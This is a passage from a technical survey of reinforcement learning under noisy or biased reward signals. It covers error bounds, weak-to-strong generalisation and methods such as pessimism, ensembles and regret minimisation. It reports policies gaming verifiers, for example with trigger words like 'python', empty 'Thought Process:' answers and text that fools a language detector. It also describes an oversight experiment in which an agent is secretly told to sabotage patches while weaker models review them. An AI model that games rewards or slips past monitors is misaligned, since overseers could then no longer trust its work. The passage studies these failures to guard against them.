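On average, the update leaves right answers alone and makes wrong ones less likely, which is the correct direction as long as the false-positive rate keeps $J$ positive. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that the rule-based verifier rejected, so the accuracy of the estimate is limited by the accuracy of that model. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10% of rejections is enough and that, with real verifiers, the corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

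### Independence from what the policy controls

All these results assume that, given whether the answer is right, the error is independent of everything the policy can control, including the answer's wording, length, format and method. The experiments with artificial noise satisfy this assumption because they flip verdicts at random. Most rule-based checkers always give the same verdict on the same answer, so their errors behave like random ones only if they are scattered across answers in a way that training can't learn.

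Even errors that look random can persist. If 10% of the entries in an answer key are wrong, the same entries are wrong every time training returns to those questions, so repetition can't average the errors out. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question came up, and they say their experiments don't cover persistent blind spots. Correcting for the errors doesn't necessarily solve this, since Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on wrong labels that followed the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

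Estimating $J$ doesn't test the assumption. Suppose the verifier in the three-answer example accepts the trick answer every time instead of 20% of the time. Its false-positive rate on the base policy's answers rises only from 20% to 20.1%, and $J$ is still 0.70. But the trick answer now scores 1 and a good answer 0.9, so the policy that maximises the proxy gives the trick answer every time.

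## What if the errors follow a pattern the policy can learn?

If the errors follow a pattern, more data and longer training may not remove them. The outcome depends largely on whether the policy can learn to produce whatever the signal wrongly rewards. Learning theory gives the smallest error that any learner can guarantee under worst-case corruption. In training experiments with systematic errors, the results range from almost no damage to complete collapse.

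### An adversary with a tenth of the data

Under *malicious noise*, an adversary controls each training example with probability $b$ and can replace it with any case and any label. According to *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), Kearns and Li showed in 1993 that a learner can't guarantee an error below $b/(1-b)$, however much data it has. With 10% corruption, this floor is about 11%, whereas random label flips at the same rate impose no floor.

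The proof constructs two situations that the learner can't tell apart. In each, a different rule is correct, and the two rules disagree only about one kind of case, which makes up 11.1% of honest examples. Out of 100 training examples, about 90 are honest, and 10 of those show the disputed case with its correct label. The adversary uses the other 10 to show the same case with the opposite label. The learner therefore sees ten labels each way, whichever rule is correct. Any answer it chooses for the disputed case is wrong under one of the two rules, which gives an error rate of 11.1% under that rule.

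A learner that tosses a coin whenever the disputed case comes up is wrong only half as often, which lowers the floor to 5.6%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that learners with randomised predictions can get arbitrarily close to this halved floor with a reasonable amount of data, and that none can do better. The full $b/(1-b)$ therefore applies only to learners that must give a fixed answer to each case. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) states a limit corresponding to the halved floor.

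Developers usually choose the prompts themselves, so only the labels can go wrong. Blanc also considers an adversary who can change only labels but chooses which ones. By changing 10% of the labels, this adversary can flip half the labels on a case that makes up 20% of the data. The floor is then 20% for fixed answers and 10% for randomised ones. It is higher than under malicious noise because this adversary picks which honest examples to spoil, instead of getting them at random.

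Even a very low floor can be dangerous once a policy optimises against the resulting reward model. In the three-answer example, an adversary who controls one training example in a thousand can match every honest label on the trick answer with a false one. That may be enough to make the reward model overrate the trick answer, as the proxy in the example does.

### A budget for bias

Human raters are rarely adversaries, so we might instead assume a limit on the total size of their bias. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, $M$ sources, such as raters or reward models, compare the policy's behaviour with a reference policy's in each of $K$ episodes. An ideal judge would prefer the policy's behaviour with some probability, and each source's probability may differ from that. Each source's differences add up to at most $\omega$, the *deviation budget*,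 over all episodes. Regret is the total amount by which the ideal judge's probability of preferring the policy to the reference falls short of its probability of preferring the best policy to the reference.

If the learner knows how the environment responds to actions, the paper's algorithm has a regret of at most about

$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega,$$

ignoring logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the reward model. No learner can guarantee much less than the larger of the two terms. With 10,000 episodes, four sources and a budget of 100, the terms are 50 and 100. Using 100 sources instead of four lowers the first term to 10 but leaves the second unchanged, because all the sources may share the same bias.

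The lower bound for $\omega$ uses two actions, one of which the ideal judge favours by a margin of $\omega/K$. The sources favour neither action, so the learner can't tell which is better. Swapping which action is better gives a second case with identical feedback. In every episode the learner loses $\omega/K$ in one case or the other, so its total regret is at least $\omega/2$ in one of them.

Regret can be far larger if the method ignores the bias. The paper constructs a problem in which a standard method that pools all labels and treats them as unbiased has a regret of about $\omega\sqrt K$. With the numbers above, that is 10,000, the maximum possible. The paper's algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons when its estimates for them were still uncertain, since a few biased labels could do the most damage there.

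This guarantee assumes that the total error stays within the budget whatever policies the learner tries, which is a strong assumption if the errors are exploitable. In the running example, suppose the reference answer is always ordinary and the sources follow the proxy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they prefer the trick answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for an ideal judge, so each trick answer uses 0.29 units of the budget. Over 10,000 episodes, the base policy would use about 2.9 units and a policy that always gives the trick answer would use about 2,900. Developers who estimated $\omega$ from the base policy's answers would set it a thousand times too low. The algorithm uses an upper limit on $\omega$ to set its weights, and the guarantee can fail if the real total exceeds that limit.

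### When can a student beat a biased teacher?

A trained model doesn't always copy its teacher's mistakes. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start from an experiment in which GPT-4 learned from labels written by the much weaker GPT-2 and outperformed it. They prove that, under certain conditions,

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit},$$

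where the *misfit* is how far the student remains from the teacher's labels after training. All three quantities are mean squared differences.

The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth exactly and that the functions it can learn form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two is also in the set. The set is convex, for example, if training adjusts only a model's last linear layer. The trained student is then the point in the set closest to the teacher. Because the truth also lies in the set, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90°, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

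For example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of input, both with a true value of 0.5. The teacher gives 0.9 to one kind and 0.3 to the other. The student can't distinguish them, so it learns the average, 0.6. The teacher's mean squared error is 0.10, the misfit is 0.09 and the student's error is 0.01. The remaining error comes from the part of the teacher's bias that the student can represent. If the teacher had given 0.6 to everything, the student would have copied the bias exactly, so the misfit would be zero and the student would be no more accurate than the teacher.

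This makes the theorem less reassuring for stronger models. A student that can represent more functions can also fit more of the teacher's mistakes, which shrinks its guaranteed gain. A large misfit is not reassuring by itself either, since a student too limited to represent the truth would also have one. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. For students whose functions don't form a convex set, the paper combines several models, and its bound includes an extra error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

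Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a different condition, in which each example has neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. If the student labels neighbours consistently, it can't copy a mistake on one review without also mislabelling paraphrases that the teacher got right. The condition, called *expansion*, requires enough links between the teacher's correct and incorrect labels. Any sizeable share of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours that make up at least $c$ times that share of the mislabelled ones. If the student is fully consistent and disagrees with the teacher on a small enough fraction $w$ of examples, its error is at most

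$$w + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac32 c\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate. Without expansion, the limit would be $w+\alpha$.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if it appeared less often. The student was a linear classifier that used a language model's representation of each review. The table covers the reviews the rule could label and gives the student's worst result in five runs. The bounds come from a sharper version of the formula.

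| Reviews | Expansion $c$ | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

Whether a student corrects an error depends on how easily it can learn the pattern behind it. The student corrected most of the teacher's errors on negative reviews and none, on balance, on positive ones. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counts words could reproduce the rule perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". They could only estimate $c$ by trying a limited number of classifiers, so the bounds are estimates too.

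In both theorems, the student learns from a fixed set of examples, but a reinforcement learning policy generates its own, so it can move towards cases its teacher misjudges.

### Rewarding a single word

Egashira and colleagues tested this by building specific mistakes into an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Some verifiers also accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The table shows the share of new problems that two models solved after 500 training steps.

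| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula style | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

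When the trigger was "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and then reasoned mostly correctly. Once nearly every answer passed, training had almost no further effect and accuracy stalled. When the trigger was "python", the models wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented number in place of the program's output. Training rewarded this and discouraged the step-by-step arithmetic that had produced right answers.

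To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They score each answer against others to the same question, using correct verdicts, and average the scores of the answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means that those answers are better than average. They then trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as its trigger, and compared the results with the phrase's conditional advantage and its frequency before training. Four of these runs illustrate the pattern:

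| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase that goes with good answers spreads along with them, and accuracy stalls below the clean level. A phrase that goes with bad answers causes collapse if it is common at the start, but tends to die out if it is rare. Gupta and Joshi summarise this by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency. Both factors matter, but their product doesn't predict the results in the table. "Let me verify" has a negative product and did little harm, while both phrases with positive products lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

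Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" trigger unreliable. When it worked 80% of the time, the Qwen model began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. When it worked half the time, neither model exploited it. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity is calculated from correct verdicts, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that a wrong answer containing "python" earns a reward of 0.5 on average, while a well-trained honest policy earns about 0.86. This explanation is incomplete, because honest answers earn only about 0.2 at the start of training.

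In several other runs, the initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. Egashira and colleagues cut the range of accepted wrong numbers in half, so that the verifier accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. It then made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because training pushed them consistently in one direction. Another verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all correct answers, so its signal strength J was close to zero. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. OLMo kept writing in English but added repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

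Whether a policy learns to exploit the verifier's errors depends on the policy as well as the verifier. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger that ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

Using a trusted verifier once every 10 steps turned the stalls into delays. With the "python" trigger, however, the same schedule only slightly slowed the collapse, and preventing it took a trusted check every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger. They learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the faulty verifier accepted everything and nearly all the learning came from the trusted steps. This remedy is expensive if the trusted verdicts come from human experts.

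### Wrong answer keys

Wrong entries in an answer key are also systematic errors, and they persist throughout training. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied keys made from a model's own mistakes. Earlier work had reported large gains from training on such a key, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong entries were right. They removed the correct entries and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems.

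When every entry was wrong, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct entries, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on harder competition problems. The model did no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The verifier rejects every right answer to these training problems and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative on them. The theory of random errors would predict collapse, but on new problems the model still did slightly better than before training when given one attempt, and worse when given several.

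Zhu and Kang describe a "confirmation bias loop". The model earned a 149% higher average reward on the wrong answer key than on the correct one, because it already tended to make the mistakes in the wrong key, and it soon stopped exploring alternatives. A key made of random integers did even more damage, lowering accuracy to between 6.7 and 27.8 points below the untrained model's, so a wrong key can do serious harm without matching the mistakes the model already tends to make.

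With half the entries in the answer key wrong, none of the five modified training methods tested consistently beat ordinary training by more than two points. One of the five was the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, given the true error rates. That correction assumes random errors, but here a wrong answer is marked correct only if it matches the particular mistake in the key.

They found a similar problem with human errors. In a sample of 600 exercises in translating questions into database queries, 62% had faulty reference answers. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original sample than when trained on a corrected version. Forward correction again gave no consistent benefit.

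### Incomplete tests

Errors in a test suite are just as persistent, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that they did almost no harm. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, and some wrong programs pass them all. An extended version has about 105 per exercise. Zhang trained two sets of small models on the same 250 exercises, one set with the original tests and the other with the extended tests, and chose the main analyses before collecting the data.

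For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. On new exercises, the two sets of models differed by only 0.2 points, and the data make a gap of more than 0.75 points unlikely. Wrongly accepted programs were about as common at the start of training as at the end. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to seek out weak tests. Results were similar for two other small models.

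One likely reason is that these errors have little in common. An incorrect program that passes the tests for one exercise is usually useless for the next, whereas "python" worked on every question. The bias was also smaller than it appeared. Zhang checked all 2,821 accepted programs that failed the extra tests and found that only 48% were wrong. The rest failed because those tests were faulty or ambiguous.

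Zhang also scored 16 of the base model's programs per exercise before training. The exercises whose original tests passed the most bad programs in this audit were largely the ones where training later rewarded bad programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This kind of audit is useful as long as training doesn't create new errors. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and mostly trained for 400 steps, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

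### Judges that accept empty answers

When a language model acts as the verifier, a single phrase may pass as a correct answer to every question. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which the verifier tended to accept the opening words of a solution even if no solution followed. By the end of training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

In a second case, Li, Wu and Liu trained policies on the MATH problems against a judge that answered only yes or no. Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and the behaviour became fixed within about 170 steps. The runs differed only in their random seed, so whether a policy finds such an error can depend on chance, and one successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

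Retraining the judge to reject the phrases that fooled it prevented all eight collapses of this kind across two datasets. A new search still found phrases that the retrained judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Those rates won't necessarily lead to collapse, since the "python" trigger was harmless even with a 50% acceptance rate, but a policy that rarely finds a right answer might still gain from using such phrases.

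In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers gave each judge one of eight deliberate biases. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. The biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit, so a short training run may end before any damage appears.

### Does the structure of an error matter more than its rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the structure of the errors decides whether training slows, stalls or collapses, while the error rate decides how much accuracy the policy loses within each of these outcomes. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are the most dangerous. Random errors mostly slow learning, and systematic errors that the policy can't trigger reduce accuracy gradually or hardly at all.

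The best support comes from experiments that change only the verifier. Egashira and colleagues' models lost 3 to 6 points when the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but lost almost everything when it accepted only wrong answers containing "python". With the "Certainly" and "python" triggers, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer by the end of training, so measuring its error rate then would have revealed the problem that the initial rate did not.

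The conclusion is less convincing as an explanation of the whole literature. Gupta and Joshi use it to reconcile studies that found models robust to noise with Zhu and Kang's claim that noise is destructive, but the losses in those studies are not far apart. Lv and colleagues' model lost about 4 points on MATH-500 when they reversed the rewards on 40% of questions at random, and Zhu and Kang's lost a little over 3 when half of the key was wrong. The base models and training methods differed, so these figures aren't conclusive, but they don't show that patterned errors were much worse. Zhu and Kang's database experiment has no comparison with random errors at the same rate, so it can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the error rate either.

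Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most used mathematical tasks, and few trained models with more than 32 billion parameters. Several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge.

The reliance on Qwen may exaggerate how readily models exploit errors. In one study in the survey, six models first learned from examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two, both Qwen models, then cheated so much during reinforcement learning that their true reward collapsed. The others, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment with random errors on 30% of questions, a rate Qwen tolerated well. A moderate rate of random error may therefore be more dangerous for some models than an opportunity to cheat. OLMo, like Qwen,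 collapsed with the "python" trigger but tolerated random errors, so the contrast between patterned and random errors isn't unique to Qwen.

The focus on mathematics matters because a shortcut that works on every arithmetic question may have no equivalent in other tasks, and Zhang's programming exercises seem to have had none. However, the judges whose biases policies learned to exploit graded answers against written criteria, a method developers also use for medical advice and creative writing.

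Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiments on a larger model, OLMo3-32B, for 250 steps and saw the same delays, stalls and collapse. Zhu and Kang tested a model with 685 billion parameters, but with faulty reference answers rather than a trigger that works across questions. Neither study shows whether larger models discover exploits that smaller ones miss. Gupta and Joshi note that a policy too weak to produce a trigger can't exploit it, so errors that did no harm in small models, including Zhang's, may still harm more capable ones.

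## Which training methods are built on these bounds, and do they work?

Several training methods are built on these bounds, and most beat simpler ones in at least some tests. Each needs an input that the training signal can't supply, such as a limit on the signal's errors or a source of trusted feedback. If that input is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Pessimistic optimisation

*Pessimism* means optimising a cautious estimate of the reward instead of the best guess. Suppose we know a *confidence width* $w(\pi)$ for every policy, a number large enough that the policy's proxy reward and true reward differ by at most $w(\pi)$. A pessimistic learner picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $J_{\hat R}(\pi) - w(\pi)$. For any other policy $\pi$,

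$$J_R(\hat\pi) \ge J_{\hat R}(\hat\pi) - w(\hat\pi) \ge J_{\hat R}(\pi) - w(\pi) \ge J_R(\pi) - 2w(\pi).$$

The regret is therefore at most twice the best policy's width. The bound no longer includes the largest overestimate, which dominated it for plain maximisation. Buckman and colleagues prove that subtracting only a fraction $\alpha$ of the width leaves $1-\alpha$ times the largest width in the bound.

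A pessimistic learner picks the good action in the example with 1,000 actions, where plain maximisation almost always fails. A standard 95% confidence calculation gives the well-tested good action a width of about 0.02 and every other action a width of 2.3, which is more than the whole range of rewards. The cautious estimate is therefore about 0.97 for the good action and below zero for the rest.

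Buckman and colleagues confirmed this advantage in a small grid world, where a learner with proper widths outperformed imitation and plain maximisation. They had no usable way to compute widths for neural networks, so in four simplified Atari games they penalised departures from the policy that had collected the data. This amounts to assuming the greatest possible uncertainty about everything that policy doesn't do. The penalised learner usually matched or outperformed imitation, but in Freeway it barely improved on imitation even where plain maximisation was nearly optimal. The penalty also doesn't vanish with more data, so the learner may never reach the best policy.

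Computing a width for a language model requires assuming how rewards generalise to new answers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that if values depend linearly on known features, the data need to cover only the policy's average features, not each of its actions. But if the trick answer shares the features of good answers, it will also get a small width.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling by returning the answer with the highest lower confidence limit. The method's regret shrinks as one over the square root of the amount of data, and the data only need to cover the best answers. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) develops a pessimistic form of DPO that, unlike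 the chi-squared version of Huang and colleagues, doesn't assume the base policy produced the data.

These widths account for errors from limited data but not for rater bias. Suppose raters consistently overrate the trick answer, as the proxy in the running example does, and the width for good answers is 0.05, which gives them a cautious score of 0.95. The trick answer's cautious score is 1.2 minus its own width, so it outscores good answers once that width falls below 0.25. More labels from the same raters shrink the width, which makes this failure more likely.

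### Disagreement between reward models

Developers often estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and comparing their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. The last two are forms of pessimism.

They fail when the models share an error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from the standard formula for the variance of the average error of $m$ models:

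$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1m + \frac{m-1}{m}\,\rho\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each model's error and $\rho$ is the average correlation between errors. With five models and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is $0.6\sigma^2$, no better than fewer than two independent models would give. No number of additional models can bring it below $0.5\sigma^2$.

Disagreement among reward models doesn't reveal the error they share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by raising an answer's true quality and lowering every model's error by the same amount, which leaves all the scores, and therefore the disagreement, unchanged. If five reward models all give the trick answer 1.2, the estimated uncertainty is zero.

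*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles didn't prevent. A likely cause, according to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), is that developers often fine-tune all of an ensemble's members from the same base model.

Measuring the error that all the models share requires outside evidence. A single stronger judge isn't enough, because its random error can't be distinguished from the shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judges can separate these two kinds of error, provided the judges' errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors. They suggest pairing an exact checker with a held-out model, since two similar language models would probably violate the independence assumption.

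### Minimising the worst-case regret

Another approach specifies a set of plausible true rewards and prepares for the worst of them. Maximising the lowest reward in the set is a form of pessimism, and the max-min method for correlated proxies works this way. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead minimise the largest regret:

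$$\min_\pi\ \max_{R\,:\,\lVert R-\hat R\rVert_1\le\delta}\Big[\max_\beta J_R(\beta) - J_R(\pi)\Big].$$

Here $\beta$ is the policy we would have chosen if we had known $R$, and the *radius* $\delta$ limits the sum of the proxy's errors over all possible answers to a prompt. The method is named after the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one probability distribution must move to become another. Wang and colleagues start with distributions over reward functions, but only the average reward affects a policy's expected reward, so the problem reduces to this formula.

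Minimising worst-case regret produces less cautious policies than maximising worst-case value. Suppose the proxy scores all three answers correctly and the radius is 1.2. A policy that always gives good answers would lose 1.2 in value if the entire error fell on them, but its regret would be only 0.7, because the first 0.5 of the error just removes the good answer's lead over the ordinary one. Maximising worst-case value produces an even split between good and ordinary answers, while minimising worst-case regret produces 71% good answers.

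The optimal policy gives each answer below the top-scoring one a probability of $(\hat R(a)-t)/\delta$ if its score exceeds a threshold $t$, and zero otherwise. The top answer gets the remaining probability. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all answers correctly, this policy gets at least as much true reward as the policy that maximises worst-case value.

With the running example's proxy, the ranking is wrong and the comparison reverses:

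| Proxy | True reward, best worst-case value | True reward, least worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Overrates the trick by 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

In the bottom row, the regret method gives 58% trick answers and 42% good ones. The radius is correct and the regret of 0.58 is exactly the maximum the guarantee allows, yet the policy is worse than the base policy, which earns 0.549. The formula doesn't include the base policy, so it leaves out the evidence that the base policy almost never gives the trick answer.

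Wang and colleagues can't compute this policy for a language model, so they approximate it by adding a bonus to the reward in GRPO. The bonus is larger for sampled answers with a high proxy reward and a low current probability, which keeps training from settling on one high-scoring answer too soon. A rare answer that exploits a flaw in the proxy would also get a large bonus.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, trained against a proxy that agreed with a separate, stronger reward model on 85.7% of comparisons. The table shows the highest gain each method achieved, measured by the stronger reward model and averaged over five runs.

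| Method | Peak gain |
|---|---|
| Regret method, spread bonus and growing radius | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Regret method, bonus for one answer only | 1.17 |
| Five reward models, average minus variance | 1.00 |
| Five reward models, average | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

The gap between the regret methods and the worst-case value method supports the theory. The gain over ordinary GRPO was smaller and depended on refinements that the simpler regret method lacks. Wang and colleagues also used the stronger model to tune the method's settings, so a developer without such a model may get worse results. The ensembles did poorly, but their members were smaller than the main proxy. The methods performed about equally well with a proxy that agreed with the stronger model 95.2% of the time.

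The radius is the most important input. Wang and colleagues suggest initially estimating it from the differences between the proxy's and the stronger model's scores on a sample of the initial policy's answers. In the running example, a sample of 100 answers would probably not include the trick answer, so the estimated radius would be zero. With any radius below 0.2, the method produces a policy that always gives the trick answer. A very large radius pushes the policy towards choosing uniformly among all possible texts, nearly all of which are nonsense.

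Their best version increases the radius as the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy grows. They justify this with the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, treating the exponential average of the errors in it as a constant. That average is constant during training, but it is unknown, and rare errors can dominate it.

### Adjusting caution after mistakes

If nobody knows how cautious a system should be, it can adjust its caution as it makes mistakes. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this when a system chooses an action in use, without changing the policy's training. At each step, an agent proposes several actions with utility scores $U(a)$, including a safe default $a_0$. Overseers, such as weaker models, score each action too. The system takes the action with the highest

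$$U(a) - \lambda_t \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|,$$

where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$. The sum measures how differently the overseers rate the action and the default. The system then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates its caution by

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target loss rate and $\eta$ the step size. A harmful action makes the system more cautious, and safe actions gradually relax it.

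The guarantee follows from adding up these updates. Assume that the default never causes a loss and that above some level $\bar\lambda$ the system always chooses it. Caution can then never exceed $\bar\lambda + \eta$, because it only falls once it is above $\bar\lambda$. After $T$ steps the average loss is therefore at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}.$$

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chooses. With $\bar\lambda = 3$, $\lambda_0 = 0$, $\eta = 0.3$ and 300 steps, the extra term is 3.7 percentage points.

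Errors by the overseers mainly affect $\bar\lambda$. If their maximum errors add up to $\sigma$, Overman and Bayati prove that the penalty for any action changes by at most $2\sigma$. Suppose accurate overseers would penalize every harmful action by at least $\kappa$, and no action's utility exceeds the default's by more than $B$. The level of caution that excludes all harmful actions is then at most $B/(\kappa-2\sigma)$. For $B = 0.7$ and $\kappa = 1$, a total error of 0.3 raises this bound from 0.7 to 1.75. At a total error of 0.5 or more, the lemma gives no bound, because the errors could make a harmful action look identical to the default.

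Even accurate overseers can make the system perform badly, because the penalty ignores whether an action is better or worse than the default. In the running example, suppose ordinary answers are the default, the proxy supplies the utilities, and one overseer scores answers by their true reward. Good and trick answers are both 0.5 away from the default, so they get the same penalty, and the trick answer always beats the good one. With a 5% target, the system settles at 5% trick answers and 95% ordinary ones, for a true reward of 0.475. An overseer who scored only how suspicious an answer looked would avoid this problem.

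Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each issue, and the most thorough patch had a 50% chance of being written under a secret instruction to insert a vulnerability. The default was the least thorough patch, which was never sabotaged. Ten instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, and each instance saw only four random files from the project.

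| Target rate | Sabotaged patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept close to its targets, but the overseers contributed little. Choosing at random between the default and the most thorough patch, at the same 5% sabotage rate, would solve about 13.5% of issues. The method beat this kind of random choice by at most 1.2 percentage points at any target tested. Most of the control over the sabotage rate therefore came from the feedback after each choice, when the experimenters told the system whether the patch was sabotaged.

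The overseers were more useful in a text adventure game with ethical choices. With a 15% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of game reward. A random mixture with the same violation rate would have lost about 8 of the unconstrained agent's 54 points.

A deployed system would rarely get such reliable feedback. If the errors in the observed losses average out, their effect fades with time, but a consistent bias can raise the real loss rate permanently. For example, if reviewers notice only half of the harmful actions, a system that keeps observed harm at 5% may cause harm 10% of the time. Overman and Bayati also warn that the method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average and becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong.

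### Evidence from other states

The remaining approach changes the data instead of the objective. In the decision process of Everitt and colleagues, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it has no other evidence to correct a falsely high reward observed in a corrupt state. With *decoupled feedback*, the agent can also learn about a state's reward from elsewhere, for example by watching an expert avoid the state, reading a story about what happens there, or receiving a careful human evaluation of it.

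Suppose there are two states, and at most one of them gives false reports. In each state, the agent receives a report that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If this were false, both states would be giving false reports, so it must be true. An ordinary agent would receive a report about each state only while in that state, so it couldn't rule out that both are worth 0 or that both are worth 1.

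In general, let at most $q$ states give false reports. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that can reach every state will learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time if, for every state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- The agent can observe the state's reward from a state known to be safe.
- The agent can observe it from more than $2q$ different states.

The second condition works by majority vote, because at most $q$ reports can be wrong and all the correct ones agree. In the earlier environment with a thousand states and two swapped rewards, observing each reward from five states would be enough. The Bayesian agent's regret per step, which was 0.999 there, would then approach zero.

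This is the strongest guarantee in this section, since it removes the effect of the corruption instead of limiting it. It requires either a safe state or a correct value of $q$. If a supposedly safe state is corrupt, the agent accepts its false reports. If three of five observing states give the same false report, the agent learns the wrong reward, and collecting more reports from those states won't correct the error.

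The assumption suits a faulty sensor, which distorts what the agent observes from one place but not from others. It suits human judgement less well, because a rater who favours flattery will do so wherever the agent is, and other raters may share the bias. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken evaluations and irrational behaviour by the human supervisor probably need different assumptions. For such errors, developers need feedback whose accuracy doesn't depend on the same raters, such as the periodic trusted checks that Egashira and colleagues tested.

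## Do the assumptions hold for frontier models?

Most of the assumptions don't hold, as far as published measurements show. Verifier errors cluster on particular questions, some verifiers get much worse as the models they check get stronger, and a policy can move so far over a long answer that the bounds on movement no longer limit anything. Most of the measurements come from open models, or from frontier models that newer ones have replaced, because the leading developers publish little about the verifiers and penalties they train with.

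### Do errors cancel out?

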